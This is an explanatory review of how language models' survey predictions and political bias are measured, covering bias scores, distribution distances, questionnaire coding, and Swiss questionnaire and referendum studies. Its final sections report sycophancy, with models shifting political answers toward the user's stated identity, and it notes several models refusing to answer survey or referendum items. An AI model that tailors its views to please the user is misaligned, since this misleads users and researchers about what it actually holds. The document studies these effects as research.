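A model can closely match the observed share of yes-answers and still be wrong about the respondents. In *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each answer option. They used two-option questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, with answers collected between 2017 and 2021.

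For six questions, Wu and Xiao gave the model only a description of the survey population and asked how a randomly drawn respondent had answered. The error in the last column, like a bias score, is the model's probability of a yes minus the weighted share of people who answered yes.

| Question (answer counted) | People | Jev | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a retirement account | 56.4% | 69.7% | +13.3 |
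| Has debt from medical bills | 30.0% | 32.0% | +2.0 |
| Public education will improve by 2050 | 44.7% | 28.7% | −16.0 |
| The country will be more politically divided by 2050 | 70.0% | 76.7% | +6.7 |
| Men and women are similar in their approach to parenting | 33.5% | 57.0% | +23.5 |
| Men and women are similar in what they are good at in the workplace | 63.3% | 61.3% | −1.9 |

Each question had more than 1,000 respondents, so sampling error can't explain the largest gaps. The model's variability can't either, because Wu and Xiao sent each request three times and the probabilities usually stayed within 2 points of each other.

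The workplace question has the smallest error of the six. Wu and Xiao then told the model each respondent's sex and whether the person claimed to have traditional values. These are the shares who said that men and women are similar in the workplace.

| Group | People | Jev | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with traditional values | 56.3% | 16.0% | −40.3 |
| Women with traditional values | 62.4% | 19.7% | −42.7 |
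| Men without traditional values | 78.0% | 80.7% | +2.7 |
| Women without traditional values | 72.7% | 84.7% | +12.0 |

Traditional values are associated with a lower share, but the difference is about 10 to 22 points, while the model predicted 65. The error of −1.9 alone would not reveal that the model greatly exaggerated this difference.

The total was right even though the errors in the four groups don't cancel out, because the 61.3% came from a separate request about the whole population. Questionnaire Modeling would instead average the predictions for particular people, and the published figures are enough to estimate that average. If half the respondents were men and about three quarters of each sex claimed traditional values, the group shares reproduce the overall human shares on both the workplace and the parenting question. With those proportions, the model's group predictions average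 as follows.

| Question | People | Jev, asked about the population | Jev, average over groups (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 63% | 61% | 34% |
| Parenting | 34% | 57% | 29% |

The error on the workplace question grows from −2 to about −29 points, and the error on parenting shrinks from +23.5 to about −4.5. The first method makes Jev look accurate about the workplace and badly wrong about parenting, and the second does the reverse. A consistent forecaster would give the same total either way, because the groups make up the population.

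A mean prediction depends on how the researcher obtained it, and even a correct mean doesn't show that the model can predict which people hold the view. On parenting, the estimated overall error was small, but the model's predictions were 15 to 19 points too low for people with traditional values and 28 to 39 points too high for everyone else.

Questionnaire Modeling makes it easy to break the mean down by group, because the researcher already has a prediction for every person. The researcher could sort the politicians by party and calculate a score for each party without running the model again. The scores would be rough, since the yes-share of 50 people has a standard error of up to 7 points, but an error of 40 points would be obvious.

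Wu and Xiao checked two possible explanations for the workplace result. When they gave the model the survey's 2017 dates and asked for answers from that period, most of the loss in accuracy remained. When they removed the survey's name and question codes, the predictions got worse. They chose their questions partly based on earlier results and tested only one version of one model, so the study doesn't show how common such errors are.

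Correct means on separate questions are also weak evidence that a model gets combinations of answers right. In one of the surveys, 52% of people had credit-card debt and 41% had a car loan. With those shares, the proportion with both could be anything from 0% to 41%. It was 28% in the survey, but 16% in the population that Wu and Xiao generated with Jev's probabilities. Their result also depended on which of the two debts the model predicted first. Anyone who uses a model to simulate whole respondents needs to test the combinations directly.

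### Errors that change direction with the topic

In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) gave models survey questionnaires and compared the answers with those of human respondents. They did this to decide between the common view that models can represent the population and the view, held by many critics of simulated surveys, that models reproduce the opinions of particular social groups, such as educated liberals.

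Suppose the yes-share among graduates is 10 points above the population's on one question and 10 points below it on another. A model that reflects graduates' opinions should predict too high a yes-share on the first question and too low a yes-share on the second. If its errors match graduates' opinions on one question, pensioners' on the next and no group's on the third, no single group explains them.

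Boelaert and colleagues found that the models' answers were strongly biased and varied little on each topic, and that the direction of the bias changed randomly from one topic to the next. According to the preprint of *Machine Bias*, the answers to each question covered only a small region of "social space", and the region was different each time. *Les LLM ont-ils leur propre vision du monde ?* (2024), the abstract of a talk with the same findings, adds that the bias was hard to relate to any given social group. Boelaert and colleagues call this pattern "machine bias" and conclude that models cannot yet replace people in opinion research.

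Motoki et al. (2025) reached a compatible result by comparing ChatGPT with the average American. They found that the model had political leanings, but the strength and direction of these leanings depended on the theme.

If this is right, a bias score on one question doesn't reliably predict the score on another, and averages of signed scores are misleading. Suppose a model is off by 20 points on every question, with a random sign each time. Its average signed score would typically be about 8 points from zero over seven questions and 2 points from zero over a hundred. Someone who saw only the second average would think the model was almost unbiased, although it is off by 20 points on every question. Reporting the average absolute score as well would prevent this mistake.

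The errors may not be entirely random, because different models tend to make the same ones. Bang and colleagues found that when their most accurate model missed a survey result by more than 5 points, the second most accurate model erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Measured by squared distance, the two models' predictions were almost three times closer to each other than to the real results. The direction of the errors may therefore have a common cause, such as similar training text, even if it has no simple relation to social groups. This makes agreement between models weak evidence that either of them is right.

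Huang and Lee's vaccine results are an exception, since GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 erred in opposite directions. This may be because Huang and Lee had the models predict individual people's answers from short profiles, while Bang and colleagues mostly asked for a percentage.

If a share p of the answers to a yes/no question is yes, their variance is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. A model whose answers vary too little therefore has a yes-share too close to 0% or 100%, and it gets a large score unless people are nearly unanimous too. For example, the 70B Llama's yes-share on parenting is 3%, against parliament's 30%.

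Language models' predictions can vary too little or too much, depending on the model. In Huang and Lee's study, the variance of GPT-5.4-mini's predictions on vaccine safety was 0.26 times that of people's answers. The ratio was 0.91 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was 0.71 for a simple statistical model given the same information about each person.

The measured gap also depends on how the model is questioned. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions from a survey of about 60,000 Americans. When they had it play a member of a demographic group twenty times, it often gave the same answer every time. When they asked it for the group's percentages instead, its answers were spread slightly more widely than people's.

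### Distances between whole distributions

Many studies of survey prediction report a distance between two sets of answer shares instead of a signed gap. Total variation distance adds up the absolute differences between the shares and halves the result:

total variation = ½ (|p₁ − h₁| + |p₂ − h₂| + … + |pₖ − hₖ|)

Here p₁ to pₖ are the model's shares for the k options and h₁ to hₖ are people's. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) describes the measure as the proportion of answers that would need to switch to a different option for the two distributions to agree.

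With two options, the shares are p and 1 − p for the model and h and 1 − h for people, so

½ (|p − h| + |(1 − p) − (1 − h)|) = ½ (|p − h| + |h − p|) = |p − h|

On a yes/no question, total variation is the absolute value of the bias score. A total variation of 15 points can therefore mean that the model overestimates the share of yes-answers by 15 points or underestimates it by the same amount.

Santurkar and colleagues use a different measure, the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far the answers have to move. They number the options in order and find the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving all the answers by one step counts as 1. They divide this distance by the largest possible distance and subtract the result from 1 to get an alignment score. With two options there is only one step, so the distance is again |p − h|, and a bias score of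 +15 or −15 becomes an alignment of 0.85.

Total variation and Wasserstein distance can differ when a question has more than two options. In an example from Santurkar and colleagues, everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale that ends in "not at all". One model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". Total variation is 100% for both models. The Wasserstein distance is 1 for the first and 3 for the second, which gives alignments of 0.67 and 0.

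The signed gap on a folded scale loses even more information. Suppose 40% of people strongly agree with a statement, 10% agree, 10% disagree and 40% strongly disagree. The table compares four invented models with these responses.

| Model's shares, from strongly agree to strongly disagree | Signed gap after folding | Total variation | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 40%, 40%, 10% | 0 | 60% | 0.60 |
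| 50%, 10%, 10%, 30% | +10 | 10% | 0.30 |
| 30%, 10%, 10%, 50% | −10 | 10% | 0.30 |
| 40%, 20%, 0%, 40% | +10 | 10% | 0.10 |

The first model predicts moderate opinions where the public is polarised, yet its bias score is zero. The second and third models err in opposite directions, which only the signed gap distinguishes. The last model differs from survey respondents only by shifting some mild disagreement to mild agreement, which the Wasserstein distance treats as a small error.

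Gemini 3 Flash predicted the average answer on vaccine safety well but the distribution of answers poorly. Its average was only 0.05 points too high on the five-point scale, but it put 63% of respondents in a single category. The Wasserstein distance between its predictions and the real answers was 0.38, compared with 0.16 for the simple statistical model.

The Wasserstein distance assumes that every step on the scale is equally large and that the options have a natural order, so it doesn't suit a question about which party people voted for. Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals out of the distance and compare them separately. They give a final option such as "neither" the average of the other options' numbers, which is a reasonable guess about where these people stand.

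Jensen–Shannon divergence, another common measure, averages the two distributions and calculates how much each differs from that average. It is

½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ / mₖ) + ½ Σ hₖ log₂(hₖ / mₖ)

where mₖ is the average of pₖ and hₖ, and the sums run over all options. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. Unlike total variation, it gives more weight to a gap near 0% or 100%. If people say yes 45% of the time and a model predicts 55%, the divergence is 0.007. If people say yes 89% of the time and a model predicts 99%, it is 0.037, about five times as much for the same 10 points. This makes sense if the concern is that a model has almost erased a minority, but the result no longer translates into percentage points.

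These distances cannot replace the signed gap because they do not show its direction. For questions with more than two options, it is best to ask the model for each option's share and report a distance on the original scale alongside the signed gap.

### How well models predict polls

Studies of poll prediction show how large a gap to expect from ordinary forecasting error. On polls taken after the models' training, the best of Bang and colleagues' sixteen models was as accurate as a random sample of 49 respondents, and the weakest was as accurate as a sample of 7. On an evenly divided yes/no question, the typical error would be about 7 percentage points for the best model and 19 for the weakest. Even the best of these models could therefore score +7 on one such question through forecasting error alone, without favouring either answer.

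The errors were also uneven. On the older surveys, the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's total squared error. Accuracy was lower for surveys in Africa and Latin America than for those in the United States and Western Europe. On 21 questions from the General Social Survey, Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as a sample of 345 respondents, compared with 13 to 79 for the other six survey programmes. Bang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised some of the published results, so a small score on a famous survey may partly reflect memory.

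Older models did worse on a question where opinion was changing quickly. Parikh and colleagues used daily predictions made by nine model configurations during the 2024 American presidential campaign. All nine overestimated the share of people with a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris. The median prediction was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o predicted more than 80%. Giving the models internet access didn't consistently help. The researchers had to leave out several other models that refused to give usable percentages, so the nine may not be typical.

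Simulations of past elections can look accurate. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) describes a simulation of voting in the 2021 Czech parliamentary election, based on the social characteristics of people in a survey panel. With GPT-4o models, the average error in the parties' vote shares was in the same range as that of late polls by three Czech agencies. But the polls were taken before the election, while the models were trained after it, and their training data may have included the result.

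Models predict more accurately when given some real data. Imam gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 a country's overall result and asked them to predict how groups such as age bands answered. The predictions' total variation distance from the published figures was about 6 points on familiar opinion surveys and 3 to 4 points on new questions. Imam's company sells a competing model, which makes these favourable figures for Claude somewhat more credible.

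Bang and colleagues also tested whether answers to other questions help, as in Questionnaire Modeling, but they showed the models overall results instead of one person's answers. On four weekly poll reports, Claude Fable 5.2 without any examples was as accurate as a sample of 30 respondents. This rose to 31 respondents with 29 real results from other pollsters' surveys in the same week, 33 with results from the previous week's report, and 54 with results from the same survey. The increase from 30 to 54 lowers the typical error on an evenly divided question from about 9 points to 7.

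The gain was largest when the examples included a closely related item, such as another politician's popularity. Accuracy, measured in respondents, then rose more than fivefold for the strongest models. Without a related item, four strong models gained 28% to 41%. If the same pattern holds for individual answers, the Swiss scores should be more reliable for redistribution than for stay-at-home parenting, because the 60 policy questions include some closely related to redistribution, such as the inheritance tax, but none as closely related to stay-at-home parenting.

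## Whether the score measures political leaning

To turn bias scores into a measure of political leaning, someone has to decide which side a "yes" favours on each statement and then combine the scores. Either step can show a leaning that the model doesn't have.

### From yes and no to left and right

Haller and colleagues decided by hand whether "yes" is the liberal or the conservative answer to each statement. They count it as conservative to agree that punishing criminals matters more than reintegrating them, so a positive bias score on that statement places a model on the conservative side. A positive score places the model on the liberal side if "yes" is the liberal answer.

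The simplest way to combine several statements is to reverse the sign of the scores on the left-coded ones and average everything, so that a positive result means a lean to the right. Suppose a questionnaire has seven right-coded and three left-coded statements, and people divide evenly on all ten. A model that slightly prefers the word "no" gives "yes" a probability of 40% every time, so its bias score is −10 on every statement. The combined score is

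(7 × (−10) + 3 × 10) / 10 = −4

The model looks mildly left-wing although its answers did not depend on what the statements were about. With three right-coded and seven left-coded statements, it would have scored +4 and looked right-wing. In general, if a preference for an answer word adds b points to every bias score, it adds b × (R − L) / (R + L) to the combined score, where R and L are the numbers of right-coded and left-coded statements.

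Averaging the two groups separately solves this problem:

leaning = (average score on right-coded statements − average score on left-coded statements) / 2

In the example, both averages are −10, so the leaning is zero. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) uses a balanced formula of this kind and finds that the Political Compass exaggerates the bias of some models, including GPT-3.5.

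The Political Compass is unbalanced. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) classifies agreement as right-wing on 36 of its 62 propositions, left-wing on 20 and without political direction on six. The paper scores each answer from −2 (left) to 2 (right), with simple agreement counting as one point in the proposition's direction, so a model that simply agrees with everything averages (36 − 20) / 62, or +0.26.

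Törnberg and Schimmel argue that this imbalance makes the left-wing scores of current models more convincing, because a tendency to agree would push a model's score to the right. But this holds only if the models tend to agree. A model that always disagreed would score −0.26, and one that always strongly disagreed would score −0.52. Of the six models they tested, Llama 4 Maverick scored −0.42 and the other five scored between −1.23 and −1.10. A habit of disagreeing could therefore explain Llama 4 Maverick's score, but not the other five.

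The coding also involves judgement. For instance, Törnberg and Schimmel code the proposition about restricting monopolies as left-wing, but it counts towards neither axis in the key that Debevc and colleagues reconstructed.

### Coding the Swiss statements

When Haller and colleagues plotted their scores from liberal to conservative, only GPT-3.5 showed a consistent direction, which was liberal. They conclude that the scores "may not generalize to political bias in general".

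We can use the balanced formula to check whether the score measures political leaning. Most of the seven statements resemble Political Compass propositions that Törnberg and Schimmel coded as left- or right-wing. Based on their coding, "yes" is the right-wing answer on state security, the free market, stay-at-home parenting and punishment, and the left-wing answer on redistribution and the environment. The table leaves out digitalisation because neither answer is clearly left- or right-wing. Scores are in percentage points, and negative scores mean a lean to the left.

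| Model | Plain average of six statements | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B base | +1.8 | −1.5 |
| Llama 8B instruction-tuned | −10.8 | −12.4 |
| Llama 70B base | +3.2 | +1.4 |
| Llama 70B instruction-tuned | −9.5 | −9.1 |
| Llama 405B instruction-tuned | −2.5 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | −25.3 | −26.6 |
| A model that always answers "no" | −14.4 | +1.7 |

The last row shows a model that rejects every statement. Because of the imbalance, the plain average places it further left than any of the Llamas. The balanced score removes the entire effect of answering "no". The remaining +1.7 arises because the politicians agreed slightly more with the left-wing statements than with the right-wing ones, while this model's answers don't depend on content.

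GPT-3.5 leans left by either measure, as Haller and colleagues found. The two smaller instruction-tuned Llamas also lean left, by about 10 points, while the base models and the largest Llama are close to zero. But with only six statements, these estimates are imprecise. The standard errors of the plain averages are about 10 points for the 8B model, 5 for the 70B model and 12 for GPT-3.5, so even GPT-3.5's lean is only about two standard errors from zero. About a third of the 70B model's lean comes from the parenting statement, where it predicted the majority's answer for everyone.

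### Three results from one questionnaire

Other researchers have reached different conclusions with the same Smartvote questionnaire. ChatGPT filled in the 30-question short version for an early test in *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (2024). Seven of the 12 candidates who matched its answers best came from the Green Liberals, a centre-left party, or their youth party.

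Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave the long version to 72 models and analysed the 66 that answered enough of it. Barmettler used the answers of 184 members of the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament, as the baseline. Dropping eight budget questions left 67 items, apparently the same 60 policy questions and seven value statements that Haller and colleagues used.

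Barmettler placed the models using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of answers varies most. The main direction among the politicians' answers closely matched the usual left-to-right order of the parties. All 66 models fell in a narrow region to the left of the average member, nearest to the Green Liberals and the centrist party Die Mitte. Their positions did not differ detectably by country of origin or by whether their files were public.

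For eight leading models, Barmettler also calculated a rank correlation between a party's left–right position and the model's agreement with it. A value of −1 would mean that agreement falls with every step to the right. The average was −0.77. Agreement was generally highest with the Social Democrats and Greens and lowest with the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

*Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* suggests the opposite. The researchers selected 18 candidates, three from each of six parties, and trained a separate model on each candidate's answers to 48 policy questions. Each model then predicted its candidate's answers to 12 other questions. When the researchers mapped the political positions using these predictions instead of the real answers, the models of left-wing and centrist candidates were further right and more conservative than the candidates themselves, while the models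 of right-wing candidates were further left.

The three studies gave the models quite different tasks.

| | Predicting from a questionnaire (Haller) | Answering as oneself (Barmettler) | Imitating one candidate (*Reasoning Boosts*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model knows about a person | 60 answers in the prompt | Nothing | 48 answers used in training |
| Questions scored | 7 value statements | 67 questions | 12 policy questions |
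| Language | English | German | English |
| What the researchers recorded | Probability of "yes" | One of four answers | Yes or no |
| What a score of zero means | The average prediction matches parliament's yes-share | The answers match the average member's position | The model matches its own candidate |

Only in Barmettler's test does a model answer without being shown anyone else's answers, so a model could lean left on that test and still predict conservative politicians correctly. The results of Barmettler and of Haller and colleagues are therefore compatible, although they may also differ partly because the models were different. Barmettler tested models from as late as March 2026, while the newest that Haller and colleagues tested were from 2024.

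Prediction errors may partly explain the drift in the study of individual candidates. The fully trained models predicted between 71% and 74% of the test answers correctly. If a candidate gave the left-wing answer to all 60 questions and the model predicted 71% of the 12 test answers correctly, it would give about 3.5 right-wing answers, which would move it towards the centre. The same error rate would move the model of an equally extreme right-wing candidate to the left, so the errors would not favour either side.

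This doesn't explain why centrist candidates' models became more conservative. The researchers checked whether the arguments they had used to prepare the models for training had caused the shift. Conservative arguments produced nearly the same shift as the default ones, so the researchers suspect that it comes from the underlying model. With three candidates per party, the shift could also depend on which candidates were in the sample.

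The models also imitated left-wing candidates more accurately than right-wing ones. When the researchers reversed every answer, accuracy fell for the left-wing candidates and rose for the right-wing ones, though not to the level the left-wing candidates had started from. The researchers suggest that left-wing profiles may be easier to learn. But a preference for the word "yes" could produce much of the same pattern, because "yes" is often the left-wing answer in this questionnaire, and reversing the answers swaps yes and no as well as left and right.

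### How models vote in real referendums

Barmettler's second test used proposals that Swiss citizens had voted on. Before each federal vote, the government sends out a booklet with a summary, background information and the arguments for and against. Barmettler gave nine leading models the booklet texts for 48 votes between March 2021 and March 2026 and told them to answer only yes or no.

Each model got every proposal in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and at three levels of detail, which produced 5,094 responses. The main analysis uses the short German summaries. It excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused to answer 98% of them, and compares the other eight models' votes with the parties' official recommendations.

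The models agreed most with the left on the questionnaire, but not on the referendums. The average correlation between how far right a party is and how much the models agreed with it changed from −0.77 on the questionnaire to +0.34 on the referendums. It rose for all eight models (p = 0.008, the smallest the test can give with eight models), although none of the eight referendum correlations was significant by itself. Agreement fell by 37 points for the Social Democrats and 33 for the Greens, but only 6 for the centre-right FDP. The models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more on the referendums.

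Part of the fall comes from the change of scale. A "rather yes" counts as close to a "yes" on the four-point questionnaire, but a vote either matches a party's recommendation or doesn't. Barmettler therefore relies on the order of the parties rather than the size of the changes, which seems right.

Two models voted against nearly every proposal. Barmettler classified a yes vote as progressive on 23 proposals and conservative on 17.

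| Model | No votes on all 48 | No votes on progressive proposals | No votes on conservative proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 94% | 91% | 94% |
| Mistral Large | 83% | 78% | 88% |

Neither model's yes-share differed significantly between the two groups of proposals. Grok's was 9% on progressive proposals and 6% on conservative ones, so by the balanced formula it leaned left by just over one percentage point.

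Even so, these models could look centre-right when compared with the parties. A model that always votes no agrees with a party as often as that party recommends voting no. Barmettler notes that the left-wing parties' recommendations disproportionately favour change, so such a model would agree with them less often. An unequal number of left-coded and right-coded statements creates the same problem.

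Barmettler describes the two models as averse to change. They may instead favour the word "Nein", and the test can't distinguish these explanations because no version made "yes" the vote for keeping things as they are. An aversion to change is doubtful for Mistral because its answers varied so much by language. It voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German, 38% in Italian and 82% in Romansh. (It refused 42% of the Romansh questions, and counting those refusals as no-votes would lower the Romansh share to about 48%.) Grok was more consistent, with between 6% and 17% yes-votes in every language, but its share in German rose from 6% to 25% when it read the full booklet. Testing whether the models favour the word "Nein" or oppose change would require opposite questions and neutral labels, as in Huang's experiments.

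The other six models voted yes about half the time, so a tendency to vote no doesn't explain their move to the centre. Barmettler suggests that models may endorse progressive principles but reject specific bills once shown the trade-offs. However, the questionnaire prompts included arguments for and against each proposal, while the short referendum summaries did not. The models' votes were also 81% to 96% consistent across the three levels of detail, so more detail about the trade-offs seldom changed a vote.

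Memory is another possible explanation, because most of the results were public before the models' release. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority on 47 of the 48 proposals. It seems that remembering the results could explain the shift between parties, although Barmettler argues that it couldn't. If a model repeats the results, its agreement with each party is the share of votes in which that party was on the winning side, which is probably higher for parties near the centre than for those at either end.

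Barmettler compared votes held before and after each model's release and found no significant drop in agreement with the results. But the samples were very small. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, agreed with the majority on 75% of the earlier votes and 62.5% of the eight later ones. These answers therefore do shift to the centre, but the cause is uncertain.

The referendum test also can't provide a bias score, because Barmettler recorded only one answer per question, at temperature zero, without probabilities. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 45% on every proposal, and 48% of voters said yes on average. The average bias score would be −3, but at temperature zero the model would answer no every time and appear 48 points below the voters. Grok's 94% could come from strong opposition or from a slight preference for no repeated 45 times. Repeating the test with token probabilities would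 be worthwhile, since an official vote count gives an observed yes-share with no sampling error.

### Adapting to whoever is asking

Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether a model's measured political leaning depends on who it infers is asking. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adapt its answers to the user's views. If a model infers that a left-leaning researcher is asking, sycophancy may partly explain a left-wing answer.

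They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Political Compass and two sets of questions from the Pew Research Center, and collected 30,990 responses. They then repeated the Political Compass, the smaller Pew set and 500 questions that strongly divide Americans by party, changing only a sentence about the person asking. One version began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The table shows the share of the 500 questions on which each model's answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'.

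| Who is asking | Range across the six models |
|---|---|
| Nobody named | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Naming a conservative moved all six models to the Republican side, while naming a progressive had much less effect. The shift to the right was eight times the shift to the left, measured by Wasserstein distance. That ratio is imprecise because the shift to the left was close to zero, and it was even smaller when Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the test. But the shift to the right was larger for every model.

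They argue that the difference arises because the models already assume a left-leaning questioner when nobody is named. When asked which answer the questioner wanted to hear on 30 of the most divisive questions, the models picked the one typical of Democrats 75% of the time. This rose to 87% with a progressive questioner and fell to 19% with a conservative one. In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of the unnamed questioner mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or someone similar.

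This is weaker evidence than the effect of naming a conservative. A model that considers the Democratic answer correct might also assume that the questioner wants to hear it. When the models rated the unnamed questioner's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, close to the middle. Introducing the questioner as an ordinary American, a retiree or a student changed the answers very little. The lean to the left therefore doesn't seem to depend on the model imagining an academic, though it disappears when the user is openly conservative.

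Other experiments support the general finding that models adapt to their users. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Models moved left for users described as liberal and right for users described as conservative.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues swapped politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", in otherwise identical questions. The swap reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. A researcher who words a target statement in one side's vocabulary may therefore change the score before anyone codes the statement as left or right.

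### What this means for scores with and without a questionnaire

A zero-shot score combines whatever leaning the model has with its adaptation to an assumed questioner. One prompt can't separate the two, so Törnberg and Schimmel recommend varying the questioner's identity and reporting how much the result changes.

In Questionnaire Modeling, a model is supposed to adapt its predictions to the context to some extent. Suppose half of a parliament is left-wing and half right-wing, and 90% of the left and 10% of the right accept a left-wing statement, so the yes-share is 50%. A model that assigns "yes" a probability of 80% without any context has a zero-shot score of +30. If it predicts 90% when given a left-wing member's questionnaire and 18% when given a right-wing member's, its average is 54% and its bias score is only +4.

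This model's predictions move 10 points for the left and 62 for the right, which resembles the lopsided shift that Törnberg and Schimmel found. The difference is mostly correct here because the right-wing members' answers were much further from the model's starting point. If its prediction for the right fell only to 40%, its average would be 65% and its score +15. A left-wing default therefore affects the bias score only to the extent that the model fails to adapt.

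The questionnaire may not remove the effect of the questioner, however. The example answers describe the person answering, but no prompt identifies the person asking. If the model predicts answers as though the questioner leans left, all its predictions could shift in the same direction, and averaging over politicians wouldn't remove the shift. Törnberg and Schimmel didn't test prompts with completed questionnaires. With sixty answers in the prompt, the model probably relies less on guesses about the questioner than it does with a single question.

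A related experiment gives some reason for caution. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models comment on 450 political dilemmas and varied what the models knew about the user. Some models reacted more to the user's stated opinion and others to the user's political identity, so a test of one doesn't measure the other. Five of the models also played a person with given political views, which changed their usual position but had little effect on how far they moved towards the user. Completed questionnaires may likewise give the model a person to imitate without stopping it from adjusting to who is asking. Researchers could check by adding a sentence about the questioner's politics to the Swiss prompts and computing the bias scores again.
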